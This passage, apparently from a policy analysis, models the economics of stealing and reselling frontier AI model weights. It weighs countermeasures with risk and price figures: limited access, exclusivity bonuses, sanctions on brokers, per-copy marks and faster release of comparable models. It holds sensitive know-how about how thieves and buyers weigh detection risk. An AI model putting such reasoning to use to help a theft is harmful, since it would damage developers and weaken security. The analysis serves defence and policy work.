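A patron can reduce the risk by letting fewer people handle the complete file. In the first section's example, if only two of the ten team members have access to the weights, the chance that somebody keeps a copy falls from 18% to 4%. But the patron loses some of the deniability it was paying for. It also moves part of the risk to its own staff, who may also sell secrets, as Huang Yu did from inside a Chinese state institute for about nine years.

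The patron could also offer a bonus for exclusivity, due after ten months if no other copy has appeared. It could withhold the money without proving who had leaked the model. In the previous section's example, selling to a buyer who was likely to expose the model gave the contractor a 19% risk of punishment but a 76% risk that the developer would recognise the model in public. A $1 million bonus would therefore add $0.76 million to the expected cost of selling through a broker, turning a break-even sale into a clear loss.

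The same bonus would do little to prevent a sale to a secretive state. Such a sale has only a 9.5% chance of becoming public, so the bonus would have to be nearly $200 million, about twice the buyer's offer, to cancel the expected gain. Bonuses also have side effects. An honest contractor would lose his bonus if a colleague leaked the weights or another group stole them, and a patron short of money would be tempted to invent a leak. A hacker who saw how much the patron would pay for silence might start asking for more.

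American sanctions on brokers could lower both the price a contractor is offered and the chance of being paid. If they halved the broker's price, the break-even risk would fall from 19% to 9%. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the sanctions on Operation Zero also cover any company at least half owned by the people and firms on the list. Baker McKenzie advises businesses in vulnerability research, defence and digital assets to review their checks on customers and staff, so the sanctions also burden honest companies. Sanctions on brokers would not stop a contractor from selling directly to a state, and might encourage it by removing the easier option.

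Per-copy marks would help mainly against buyers who let outsiders use the model, and would hardly affect a sale to a secretive government. They might also lower the price, since a broker's customers would worry about being recognised. Some marks make a model's answers worse. Fear of marks would also give a careful buyer one more reason to keep the model hidden. For a patron, marks carry a risk, because the evidence that exposes a disloyal contractor may also prove the original theft.

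Releasing comparable models sooner would lower the price a state would pay for stolen weights, even if nobody caught the seller. If free models caught up with an unreleased one in five months instead of ten, the price in the earlier example would fall from $100 million to $28 million and the break-even risk from 190% to 46%. A developer that discovered a theft could also release the stolen model to its own customers. The thief's buyer would then have less of an advantage, but competitors could start distilling the model, and the developer might have to cut short its safety tests.

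Publishing weights sooner has a larger downside. Astral Codex Ten considers a future in which closed models are aligned, meaning that they reliably do what people want, while open ones are dangerous. It argues that a six-month lead would then give the closed models time to warn people and prepare for the danger. A shorter lead would leave less time, and criminals who could never have afforded a stolen frontier model would get free access to one nearly as good.
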